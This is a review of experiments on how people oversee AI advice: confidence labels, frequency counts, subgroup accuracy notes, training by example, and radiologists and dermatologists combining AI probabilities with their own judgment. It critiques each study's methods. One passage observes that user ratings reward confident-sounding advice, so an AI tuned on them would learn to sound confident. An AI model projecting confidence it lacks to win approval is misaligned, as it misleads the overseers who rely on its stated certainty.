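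In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied confidence in individual answers, expressed in words instead of numbers. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. A message in Italian described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident in each answer. The researchers called the confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated when it was the other way round.

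After participants saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated confidence and by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence. To find the source of the difference, the researchers calculated two scores that compare harmful responses with beneficial ones. A score above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Situation | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
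|---|---|---|
| Person started right, advice was wrong (harm: switching) | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Person started wrong, advice was right (harm: not switching) | 0.53 | 5.96 |

Low confidence in a right answer did the most harm, because people who had the puzzle wrong usually ignored the advice that would have corrected them. High confidence in a wrong answer did less harm, since most participants who had solved a puzzle kept their answer, perhaps because people can often check the answer to a logic puzzle. An overseer who can't check an answer might be easier to mislead.

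A real system would probably deliver less than the 20-point gain. An AI that is right on 80% of the answers it labels "highly confident" can still be calibrated in the usual sense, but Fregosi and colleagues would count the other 20% as miscalibrated. To meet their definition every time, an AI would have to identify which of its answers were wrong. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from how hard particular puzzles were.

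Participants rated the AI's usefulness after each puzzle, but these ratings were a poor measure of whether its confidence was calibrated. On a four-point scale, they gave high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a much larger gap than the one between calibrated advice (2.21) and miscalibrated advice (2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings would learn to make the AI sound confident.

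### The skin cancer experiment

The main evidence that counts work better than percentages comes from Cao and colleagues. They recruited 50 people without medical training, mostly students and other young, well-educated adults living near their university. After a short lesson on the warning signs of skin cancer, each participant judged 15 photographs, three of melanoma and 12 of harmless moles. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. Participants never learned which answers were right.

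The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs (80%). Participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing its advice. They were very cautious, initially calling 59% of the photographs cancer even though they had read that only one in five Americans develops skin cancer.

Each participant saw one of four displays. The AI's raw confidence was too high, so the researchers corrected it and showed the corrected value either as a number or as a count. For the 375 answers where the AI disagreed with the participant, they tested whether participants switched more often when the AI's confidence was higher.

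| Display | Example | People | Did switching rise with confidence? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | (none) | 11 | No (*p* = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | "AI Confidence: 82" | 13 | No (*p* = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | "AI Confidence: 72" | 13 | No (*p* = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 72 of 100 predicted benign, 51 of the 72 truly benign | 13 | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

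Only people who saw the count switched more often when the AI was more confident. But they were no better than the others at resisting wrong advice, and the small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.72). Across all four displays, participants switched in 53% of disagreements both when the AI was wrong (46 of 86) and when it was right (154 of 289), so overall they could not tell good advice from bad.

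These two results are compatible because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. Its raw confidence on the three photographs it got wrong was 94%, 82% and 64%. The 94% was for a melanoma that it called benign. At first, 43 of the 50 participants correctly said that this photograph showed cancer, but only 23 did after seeing the AI's answer. Someone who followed the AI's confidence perfectly would have made the same mistake, whatever format the confidence was shown in.

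Counts also affected how sure people were of their own answers. When the AI agreed with a participant and the final answer was wrong, the participant's confidence typically rose by 13 points with no display and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the count. Cao and colleagues see this as a sign that counts reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports one's own view. The effect may be real, but nearly two thirds of these answers came from a single photograph of a harmless mole, which the AI called cancer with only 64% raw confidence, so the result mostly shows how people responded to one uncertain answer.

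People who saw counts did not feel they understood the AI's uncertainty any better. They rated their understanding at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw the raw percentage and 3.8 for those who saw the calibrated one, and these differences were not significant.

### Problems with the frequency result

The first problem is the small sample. The 103 disagreements in the count group came from just 13 people, about eight each. If two or three of them followed the number closely, they could account for much of the result. The AI's confidence also took at most 15 different values, one for each photograph. The test treated all 103 answers as if they came from different people, which makes a pattern look more certain than it is.

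A related problem is that the researchers tested each display separately. A significant result for counts and non-significant results for percentages don't prove that the two formats differ, because a test can miss an effect in a small group. To compare the formats, the researchers needed to analyze everyone together and test whether the link between confidence and switching was stronger with counts. They did run a combined analysis that accounted for repeated answers by the same person, but it didn't include that test.

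The separate results differ widely, with a test statistic of 26 for counts and below 0.3 for every other display. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a direct comparison would have been significant if every answer had been independent. It is unclear whether it would still be significant after properly accounting for repeated answers.

In the combined analysis, people switched more often when the AI was more confident, with the odds of switching rising by about 5% for each extra point of confidence. Showing the calibrated percentage also made people more likely to switch overall, with about four times the odds of the group that saw no confidence, but that estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 1.2 to 14). Showing counts led to a smaller increase that could be due to chance.

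The count was also strange, because an AI gives the same answer to every case with the same score. If 100 photographs all get a 72% probability of being benign, it will call all 100 benign, and 72 of them will be. Participants instead read that in 100 samples like the one in front of them, the AI "would predict 72 to be benign", and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

The mistake comes from how the researchers calculated the numbers. For *n* similar cases with a confidence of *q*, they took *n* × *q* as the number the AI would call benign and *n* × *q* × *q* as the number it would get right. That would be correct only if the AI called each photograph benign at random with probability *q*. Squaring the confidence also changes how large the differences look.

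| AI's calibrated confidence | What the sentence should have been | What participants read |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 are benign | 60 predicted benign, 36 of them benign |
| 72% | 72 of 100 are benign | 72 predicted benign, 51 of them benign |
| 95% | 95 of 100 are benign | 95 predicted benign, 90 of them benign |

In the table, the percentage rises from 60 to 95, while the last number in the sentence rises from 36 to 90. Anyone who read "36" as 36 out of 100 would have thought the AI was probably wrong, when it was probably right. This could explain why people in the count group were reluctant to switch at low confidence. If so, the numbers had this effect because they were misleading, and a correct count would work less well.

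The groups also differed in more than the number format. The percentage groups saw only a short label, while the count group read a full sentence about similar samples and the AI's predictions. As with rain forecasts, some people may not know what "72" on its own refers to. A sentence such as "the AI is right in 72% of samples like this" might have helped as much as the count did.

Other research is mixed on whether people can use percentages at all. Cao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which an AI's percentage had little effect on reliance. But Li and colleagues' participants followed percentages closely enough to be misled by them, even without feedback. So it seems unlikely that people generally ignore percentages and respond only to counts.

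The evidence that no display reduced overreliance is also weak. Each group had only 18 to 24 relevant answers, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with showing counts making people anywhere from 18 percentage points less likely to 44 points more likely to accept wrong advice, compared with showing no confidence.

### "Out of 200 residents like you"

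Zukerman and Maruf came closer to testing the display this approach requires. Participants imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicts who is at risk of heart disease. In each of four scenarios, they read a description of their own health, guessed whether they were at risk, and then saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation. They rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to accept the prediction, before and after learning how reliable the AI was.

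One version of that information showed only the AI's confidence, either 90% or 65%. The other showed the same percentage with a track record based on 200 or 20 "residents like you". It also explained that "like you" meant sharing traits such as age, blood pressure and triglyceride level (triglycerides are a type of fat in the blood).

Of 101 responses, 86 passed the attention check. Of these participants, 29 saw only the confidence, 28 saw the version with the track record, and 29 saw one and then the other. The table shows how much their willingness to accept the prediction changed.

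| Participants | Information | Change at 90% | Change at 65% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Confidence only | +0.43 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Separate groups | Confidence and track record | +0.57 | −0.38 | 0.95 |
| Same people | Confidence only | +0.41 | −0.69 | 1.10 |
| Same people | Confidence and track record | +0.64 | −0.33 | 0.97 |

The gap in the last column matters most because it shows how strongly acceptance depended on the AI's reliability. In the separate groups, the gap was wider with the track record, but by a rough calculation the difference could easily be chance. Among people who saw both versions, the gap was slightly narrower with the track record. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that a count makes people more sensitive to the AI's reliability.

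The track record also did not clearly make people more willing to accept predictions in general. In the separate groups, the average change was almost the same with and without it. Among those who saw both, acceptance was slightly higher with the track record, but this could also be chance (*p* = 0.06).

The percentage had a much clearer effect than the format. Participants became more willing to accept a prediction when the stated confidence was 90% and less willing when it was 65%, in both formats and both parts of the study. Zukerman and Maruf suggest that stated confidence may have to be high before it makes people more willing to accept a prediction. A simpler explanation is that participants had assumed the AI was right more than 65% of the time, so that figure lowered their expectations.

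The reliability information may also have made people depend less on their first guess. Before seeing it, they rated their willingness to accept a prediction at about 6 out of 7 when it matched their guess and about 4 when it didn't. Among participants who saw both versions, the information lowered ratings for matching predictions by 0.27 on average and raised ratings for the others by 0.32. But a rating of 6 has more room to fall than to rise, which could explain part of the change, and the comparison between separate groups showed no significant effect.

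Self-rated numeracy made no detectable difference to how much participants changed their answers. This fits the idea that reading one finished figure is much easier than solving a Bayesian problem, although participants rated their numeracy fairly highly, averaging about 4.6 out of 6.

People preferred the version with the track record when they could compare the two. Asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the track record 90 times out of 116 and the confidence alone 10 times. They also found the track record more complete and more helpful for understanding the AI. However, that version was always shown second, and it contained everything in the other version plus extra detail, so people may have liked having more information, whatever its format. When separate groups each judged only one version, their opinions did not differ significantly.

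Participants sensibly trusted a 90% record more than a 65% one, but the study can't show whether this leads an overseer to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It measured only how willing people said they were to accept a prediction. The researchers chose the track records for the scenarios instead of calculating them from real results, and participants never learned whether a prediction came true.

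### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

Some researchers have tried telling people where an AI's uncertainty comes from. An AI that estimates house prices may be unsure because similar houses sell for very different amounts (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has seen few houses of that kind (epistemic uncertainty). Similarly, a track record of only 20 cases is too little data to estimate an AI's accuracy precisely.

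In principle, the reason for an AI's uncertainty should matter to an overseer. If the AI has seen few similar cases, someone who knows them well may be able to do better, but an expert who has only the available facts will also struggle when the outcome is hard to predict from them.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond to this distinction. In the first of two experiments, 80 Americans estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a range of prices from the AI, and revised their estimates. Half learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty". Only people who passed a test on what their term meant could take part.

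Participants relied less on the AI when its range was wider. This was the right response, because the researchers had placed the middle of the wider ranges further from the true price. The statistical model implies that people whose first estimate lay outside the range moved about 87% of the way to the middle of the narrowest ranges. For the widest ranges, they moved about 57% of the way if the uncertainty came from variation in the data and 42% if it came from the AI's lack of knowledge. The difference between 57% and 42% could be chance (*p* = 0.08).

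In the second experiment, another 80 people saw ranges that combined both kinds of uncertainty. Half of them also saw a separate rating for each kind, from "very low" to "very high". On average, the ratings didn't significantly change how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. In an additional analysis, people who saw the ratings were more likely to reject the advice completely when uncertainty was high. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the ratings encouraged more critical thinking. But the results show only how much people relied on the AI, so it isn't clear whether rejecting the advice improved their estimates.

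Participants who saw the ratings also relied less on the AI as either kind of uncertainty rose, and the drop was similar for both. They seem to have treated both only as reasons for caution. A label such as "based on few cases" may therefore make overseers more careful without helping them see when their own knowledge could be especially useful.

Replacing numbers with graphics has not produced a clear improvement either. In the customer-service experiment by Markus and colleagues, people chose the right reply 92% of the time with numbers and 91% with traffic lights over all ten emails, and found the task about equally demanding. The AI's first choice was wrong on two emails, and people did better with numbers on one and with traffic lights on the other. They also did significantly better with numbers on one email where the AI's first choice was right, which the researchers could not explain.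 Since the researchers ran a separate test for almost every email and did not vary the order, that result could be due to chance or to something particular to that email.

### What a better test would need

None of these experiments compared a count with a percentage in otherwise identical sentences. A better test would make that comparison and explain what makes cases similar in the same way in both versions. The figures should come from the AI's real record, and the AI should make enough mistakes to measure how often people accept them.

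The experiment would also have to be much larger than the one on skin cancer. Suppose that people switch to wrong advice 55% of the time when confidence is shown as a percentage, and 40% of the time when it is shown as a count. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the experimenter would need about 170 disagreements with wrong advice in each group. Cao and colleagues' participants produced fewer than two each, so a similar experiment would need about 100 people per group, and more to account for repeated answers by the same person.

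## Does telling people where an AI fails improve their decisions?

A designer can tell people which kinds of case an AI handles badly, instead of showing its confidence in each answer. Some evidence suggests this helps, but it comes from small experiments with mixed results. People seem to benefit more when they also learn how well they themselves handle those cases, or when they practise on examples and then see the correct answers. A warning doesn't help people who can't recognise the cases it covers or can't do better than the AI on them.

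### Notes on an AI's weak spots

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short notes about an AI's accuracy on particular kinds of case. They recruited 225 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what a satellite image shows, or identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the AI's answers with the notes.

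There was no real AI. The researchers fixed its answers in advance so that everyone saw the same number of mistakes in 30 cases.

| Cases | Number | AI right | Note shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 19 (95%) | No |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 (40%) | Yes |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 (20%) | Yes |
| All | 30 | 22 (73%) | |

The notes gave percentages rather than counts. A typical one was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", and others gave the rate at which the AI confused two similar categories. The software attached the notes, so participants didn't have to work out which group a case belonged to.

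| Task | Weak groups | People alone | People with the AI and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 56% | 69% |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 81% | 90% |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | about 90% | no significant difference |

People with the AI and notes did significantly better than people alone on reviews and birds. They also beat the AI on birds but not on reviews, the contrast Vaccaro and colleagues highlighted. On satellite images, people were already so accurate that a less accurate AI could do little to help them.

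But these comparisons measure the combined benefit of the AI and the notes. When people who saw the AI's answers with the notes were compared with people who saw the answers without them, the difference in overall accuracy was not significant in any task. Each group had only about 25 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about eight percentage points for reviews and birds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the notes.

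### Overriding the AI and leaning on it

Notes describing where an AI fails could improve decisions by helping people override it in its weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues found clear evidence of this in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without notes identified woodpeckers less accurately than people with no AI at all, so the AI's answers were leading them away from correct ones. The notes largely prevented this loss of accuracy.

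The notes made no significant difference in the groups of hotel reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. But a review is either genuine or fake, so reversing answers that are right 20% of the time would make them right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every marked review and accepted it on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants seem to have read "20% accurate" as a reason to think for themselves, although they were right only slightly more than half the time without help. A note such as "the opposite answer is right in 80% of reviews like this" might have worked better.

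Notes could also help people rely on the AI more in cases without a note, where the AI is right 95% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues argue that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. They describe the effect on cases without a note as the more consistent of the two effects, but the evidence is weak. People with notes were about seven points more accurate on unmarked reviews than people who saw only the AI's answers, and the gap on unmarked satellite images was about one point. The researchers reported no significant difference between these two groups on unmarked cases in any task.

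The researchers also told everyone who worked with the AI that it was 90% accurate overall, when it was right in 73% of the cases they saw. They explain that a session with a true 90% and two very weak groups would have taken too long. They add that the false figure shouldn't affect the comparison, because people with and without notes both read it. But the notes partly corrected it, so people without notes had a more misleading picture of the AI than an accurate figure would have given them.

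The weak groups were also unusually common, making up a third of cases. If an AI had the same accuracy within each group but really was 90% accurate overall, only about 8% of cases would fall in its weak groups, and there would be far fewer mistakes for notes to prevent.

The notes had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. But they may have helped people learn. Among people with notes, the fitted trend in accuracy rose by about 18 points over the 30 reviews and 9 points over the 30 birds, while the other groups showed no significant improvement.

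### An AI that estimates its own accuracy

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves, but in *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used software to find them. Their main model predicted whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a decision tree to predict when the main model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups through a series of questions about features such as age and working hours, and the display gave the main model's accuracy for the relevant group, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". This is close to "right in 165 of 200 similar cases", but it leaves out the number of cases.

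The experiment had 272 participants, who practised on 10 people and then judged another 40 for a bonus. After each decision, they learned whether they were right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40 (80%).

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

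Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. People who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only its answer, but by a rough calculation, that difference could be due to chance. They scored only 1.5 points higher than the AI alone. Showing subgroup accuracy also helped no more than showing ordinary confidence.

Participants did pay attention to the subgroup accuracy figure. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that four came with a figure below 80% and four with a figure above it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw subgroup accuracy were less likely to follow it than people who saw only its answer if the figure was low, and more likely if the figure was high. Confidence scores had the same two effects.

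Even an accurate figure can't avoid this completely, but a better way of finding the groups would leave fewer mistakes in those with high figures. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the main model was right. Behzad and colleagues trained it on the main model's training data, where that model was 90% accurate instead of 80%. The tree may therefore have learned from mistakes that weren't typical of those the model makes on new people.

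### General warnings and guidance

A warning can also describe an AI's limitations in general, without naming any group of cases. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a general warning in a preregistered study of 418 people in the UK. Participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for the AI's reliability on that image, and a map of the areas that most influenced the AI.

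Participants first received one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three had two examples each, with the AI confident in both, unsure in both, or confident in one and unsure in the other. The fifth had the same mix of one confident and one unsure example, and also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the AI's answer a lot, even though the lesion is the same.

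For each lesion, participants then rated how much they trusted the AI's assessment and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. People who had seen the limitation differed significantly from those who had seen no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Whether the examples showed a confident AI or an unsure one made almost no difference.

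Participants only gave ratings, so these results don't show whether the warning would improve decisions. The warning also gave them little help in choosing which of the 15 assessments to doubt, because "Small changes to the image can change the answer" applies to every photograph, unlike "20% accurate for this type of instance," which applies to a few.

Guidance about the overseer's abilities as well as the AI's looks more promising. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) found that displaying the AI's uncertainty did not improve team performance compared with showing only its recommendations. When the researchers added guidance on what people and the AI are each capable of, participants more often kept their own correct answer after the AI gave wrong advice, and team performance improved somewhat.

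### What people are told and what they see

An overseer can learn how accurate an AI is from a stated figure, such as "90% accurate", or by seeing how often it is right. When the two conflict, experience often has more influence. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this in an early set of large experiments. Stated accuracy affected how much people trusted a model, but less so once they had seen it perform.

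*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises results from an extended version of an earlier study, in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date. Without a stated accuracy, participants' final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change this, and stating 90% or 95% raised it only to 80%. When participants learned halfway through how accurate the model had been so far, the stated accuracy no longer had an effect.

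One possible reason for the weak effect is that people don't grasp what a figure like "75% accurate" means. Gaole He and colleagues tested this by explaining the figure with analogies from more familiar subjects. In experiments on loan decisions with 281 and 248 people, the analogies did not lead participants to rely on the AI more appropriately, even those with low numeracy. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own ability, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did. If so, describing the AI more clearly won't solve the problem.

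The influence of experience is a particular problem for accuracy figures about subgroups, because an overseer may see few cases from each one. If an AI is right in 70% of cases in a subgroup, it has a 17% chance of being right in all of the first five an overseer sees. An overseer who has seen five correct answers in a row will think the accurate figure of 70% is too pessimistic.

To learn from experience, people also need to find out what was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

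| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the right answer | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback became much more sceptical of the model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, people found that model at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right. An overseer who rarely finds out how cases turned out may therefore learn very little about an AI's reliability from months of working with it, and a stated figure could be the only useful information they have.

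Ventura and colleagues also conclude that experience mattered more than information given in advance. They divided the lesions into five sets of 15, each with a different mix of right and wrong AI assessments. The set a participant saw explained 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's actual performance, while the introductions explained only another 3%.

Much of that 31% may come from how the researchers measured it. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, their ratings would be 10 points off for a set where the AI is 80% accurate and 20 points off for one where it is 50% accurate, although nobody had learned anything. The set of lesions explained 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained another 5%. Participants never learned the right diagnoses, and there was no sign that their trust matched the AI's performance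 better as they went on.

### Teaching by example

Training can combine the two sources of information by giving people selected cases, showing them who was right, and then explaining the pattern. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried this with questions about short Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

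Participants in the training group answered nine example questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, followed by two related examples and a list of typical words from similar passages. They then wrote down a lesson such as "the AI is good at soccer". In the test that followed, they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its answer.

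The 50 people with training averaged 58 out of 100 on a measure of how well their answers matched the correct ones. So did another 50 who had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Only half of the trained participants had drawn the right lessons. That half averaged 63, compared with 54 for those who had drawn wrong or overly broad lessons. The right lessons may not have caused the higher scores, because careful people may both learn more and answer more questions correctly.

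Since so many people missed the pattern, researchers next tried describing it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that looks for groups of similar cases in which people's habits of accepting or rejecting the AI's answers reduce accuracy the most. A language model then describes each group. To sharpen the description, the software repeatedly finds cases outside the group that fit it and cases inside the group that don't, and prompts the model to revise it. The first description of one group of road photographs was highways at night in various weather conditions, and the final version added that the road had little traffic.

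In each lesson, a participant judged a case, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the group's description. They also saw how accurate people and the AI were on that group, advice on whether to use the AI for it, and a gallery of examples. The researchers tested the lessons on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, with 50 people in each condition, and on answering multiple-choice exam questions. Everyone first saw a card with facts about the AI, including its accuracy on several kinds of case. During the task, some also saw recommendations on when to use the AI.

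| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI and the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, with lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, people who took the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than those who saw only the card, and about two seconds faster per photograph. The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was much better than the participants at answering them, and because its explanations often showed when it was unsure. The recommendations did not significantly improve performance on either task.

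The traffic-light result is some of the best evidence for teaching people about subgroups, but it doesn't support just listing the AI's accuracy on each one, because people who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it. The lessons included practice, feedback, and figures for human accuracy as well as the AI's, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

Training can also backfire if it gives a distorted picture of the AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), some of the 234 participants examined an AI's answers and explanations for eight hotel reviews and were told after each one whether the AI was right. After this training, they relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The AI had been wrong on half of the training reviews, but was wrong on only a fifth of those in the main task. People who see too many failures in training can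 reasonably conclude that the AI is worse than it is. Trainers who include extra failures should therefore say how common failures really are.

### When knowing about a failure doesn't help

People who are right about 90% of the time, as they were with the satellite images, will notice most of an AI's mistakes without a warning. A warning can help more when the AI's mistakes look plausible, as they did with the woodpeckers.

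People who are told where an AI fails often can't supply a better answer themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual reasoning puzzles, of which they solved 25% alone and between 54% and 61% with an AI's help. People who saw the AI's probability for its answer agreed with it 76% of the time when it was right, but found the right answer only 38% of the time when it was wrong. If an AI solves 40% of some kind of puzzle, a warning that it usually fails on them is accurate, but someone who solves 25% should still accept its answer.

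*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got only 46 of them right, so human help should have been most valuable on these questions. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could have been chance. For such failures, an organisation may do better to send the case to a specialist, collect more information or leave the question open.

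The overseer also has to know which group a case belongs to, and designers can easily overlook this. The card in the traffic-light experiment listed the AI's accuracy as 86% for photographs with no traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 90% for those with more than five. But the task was to decide whether a photograph contained a traffic light, so anyone who knew which figure applied already knew the answer. The overseer could have used separate accuracy figures for photographs in which the AI found a traffic light and those in which it found none.

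Even overseers who are fairly good at recognizing the kinds of cases an AI gets wrong may not make better decisions, because those cases are usually a small share of the total. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 900 ordinary cases and 40% of 100 unusual ones, while the overseer is right in 70% of both.

| How the overseer decides | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 895 |
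| Overrides it in exactly the 100 unusual cases | 925 |
| Recognises 80 of the unusual cases but mistakes 90 ordinary ones for them | 896.5 |

In the last row, the overseer gains 24 correct answers by overriding the AI in 80 unusual cases but loses 22.5 by overriding it in 90 ordinary ones. Knowing where the AI fails therefore adds only 1.5 correct answers, even though the overseer correctly classifies 89% of cases as unusual or ordinary.

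When software can detect the group, it can avoid this problem by attaching the note itself, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. A program can count the words in a hotel review, but it may not be able to tell that a patient was in pain and moved during a scan, or that a document came from an office that often makes mistakes. Only the overseer can then match the warning to the case, so training has to teach overseers both how to recognise the group and how the AI performs on it.

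## What happens when clinicians see an AI's uncertainty?

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers who knew little about the task. Clinicians have years of training, often know things about a patient that the AI doesn't, and have to answer for the result. In experiments they respond to an AI's probability, but they are not clearly better than lay people at telling when the AI is right. Nearly all of these experiments used records of past patients, so wrong answers harmed nobody.

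### How radiologists combine an AI's probability with their own judgment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each condition, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each reading against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

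The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that it would give a patient with the condition a higher probability than a patient without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its probability and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

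Seeing the AI's probability helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but made their decisions worse when it was unsure, and the average combines these two effects. A probability such as 40% should prompt experts to rely on their own reading, but here the radiologists relied on theirs less.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs. It can be written in terms of odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 75% is odds of 3:

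new odds = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*.

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more often patients with the condition get that score than patients without it. An ideal reasoner gives both the AI's evidence and their own opinion a weight of 1 (*b* = *d* = 1), and also accounts for the overlap between them, since the AI and the radiologist looked at the same image. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own opinion and 0.26 for the AI's, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its score as if it were independent of their own reading.

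The second mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI shows 30%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% looks like evidence for the condition, because it is well above 10% and about 3.9 times as common among patients who have the condition as among those who don't. A radiologist using the estimated weights would therefore move from 50% to 59%. But the AI saw the same shadow. If it usually gives such images 60%, then 30% is a sign that the shadow is harmless, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate. In the real data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates rose on average, while an ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

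According to the researchers' theory, giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced the benefit of its help, whereas ignoring the overlap can make a radiologist worse off. A count of the AI's past results doesn't solve this unless it covers patients for whom the radiologist had the same suspicion, as in the human-aligned calibration described earlier. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested that idea on card players, not doctors.

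Agarwal and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion as the later fact-checking experiment by some of the same researchers. Given how radiologists actually use the AI's probabilities, most cases are best left to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's probability with their own judgment, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see that probability.

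Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well may gain more from the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment using 15 findings instead of the two in the main analysis. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This correlation was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one that gave every radiologist equal weight. The result modestly supports showing overseers their own record next to the AI's.

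### Do experts notice wrong advice?

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, to judge 24 images of skin lesions. They marked each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's mark and could move their own. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time.

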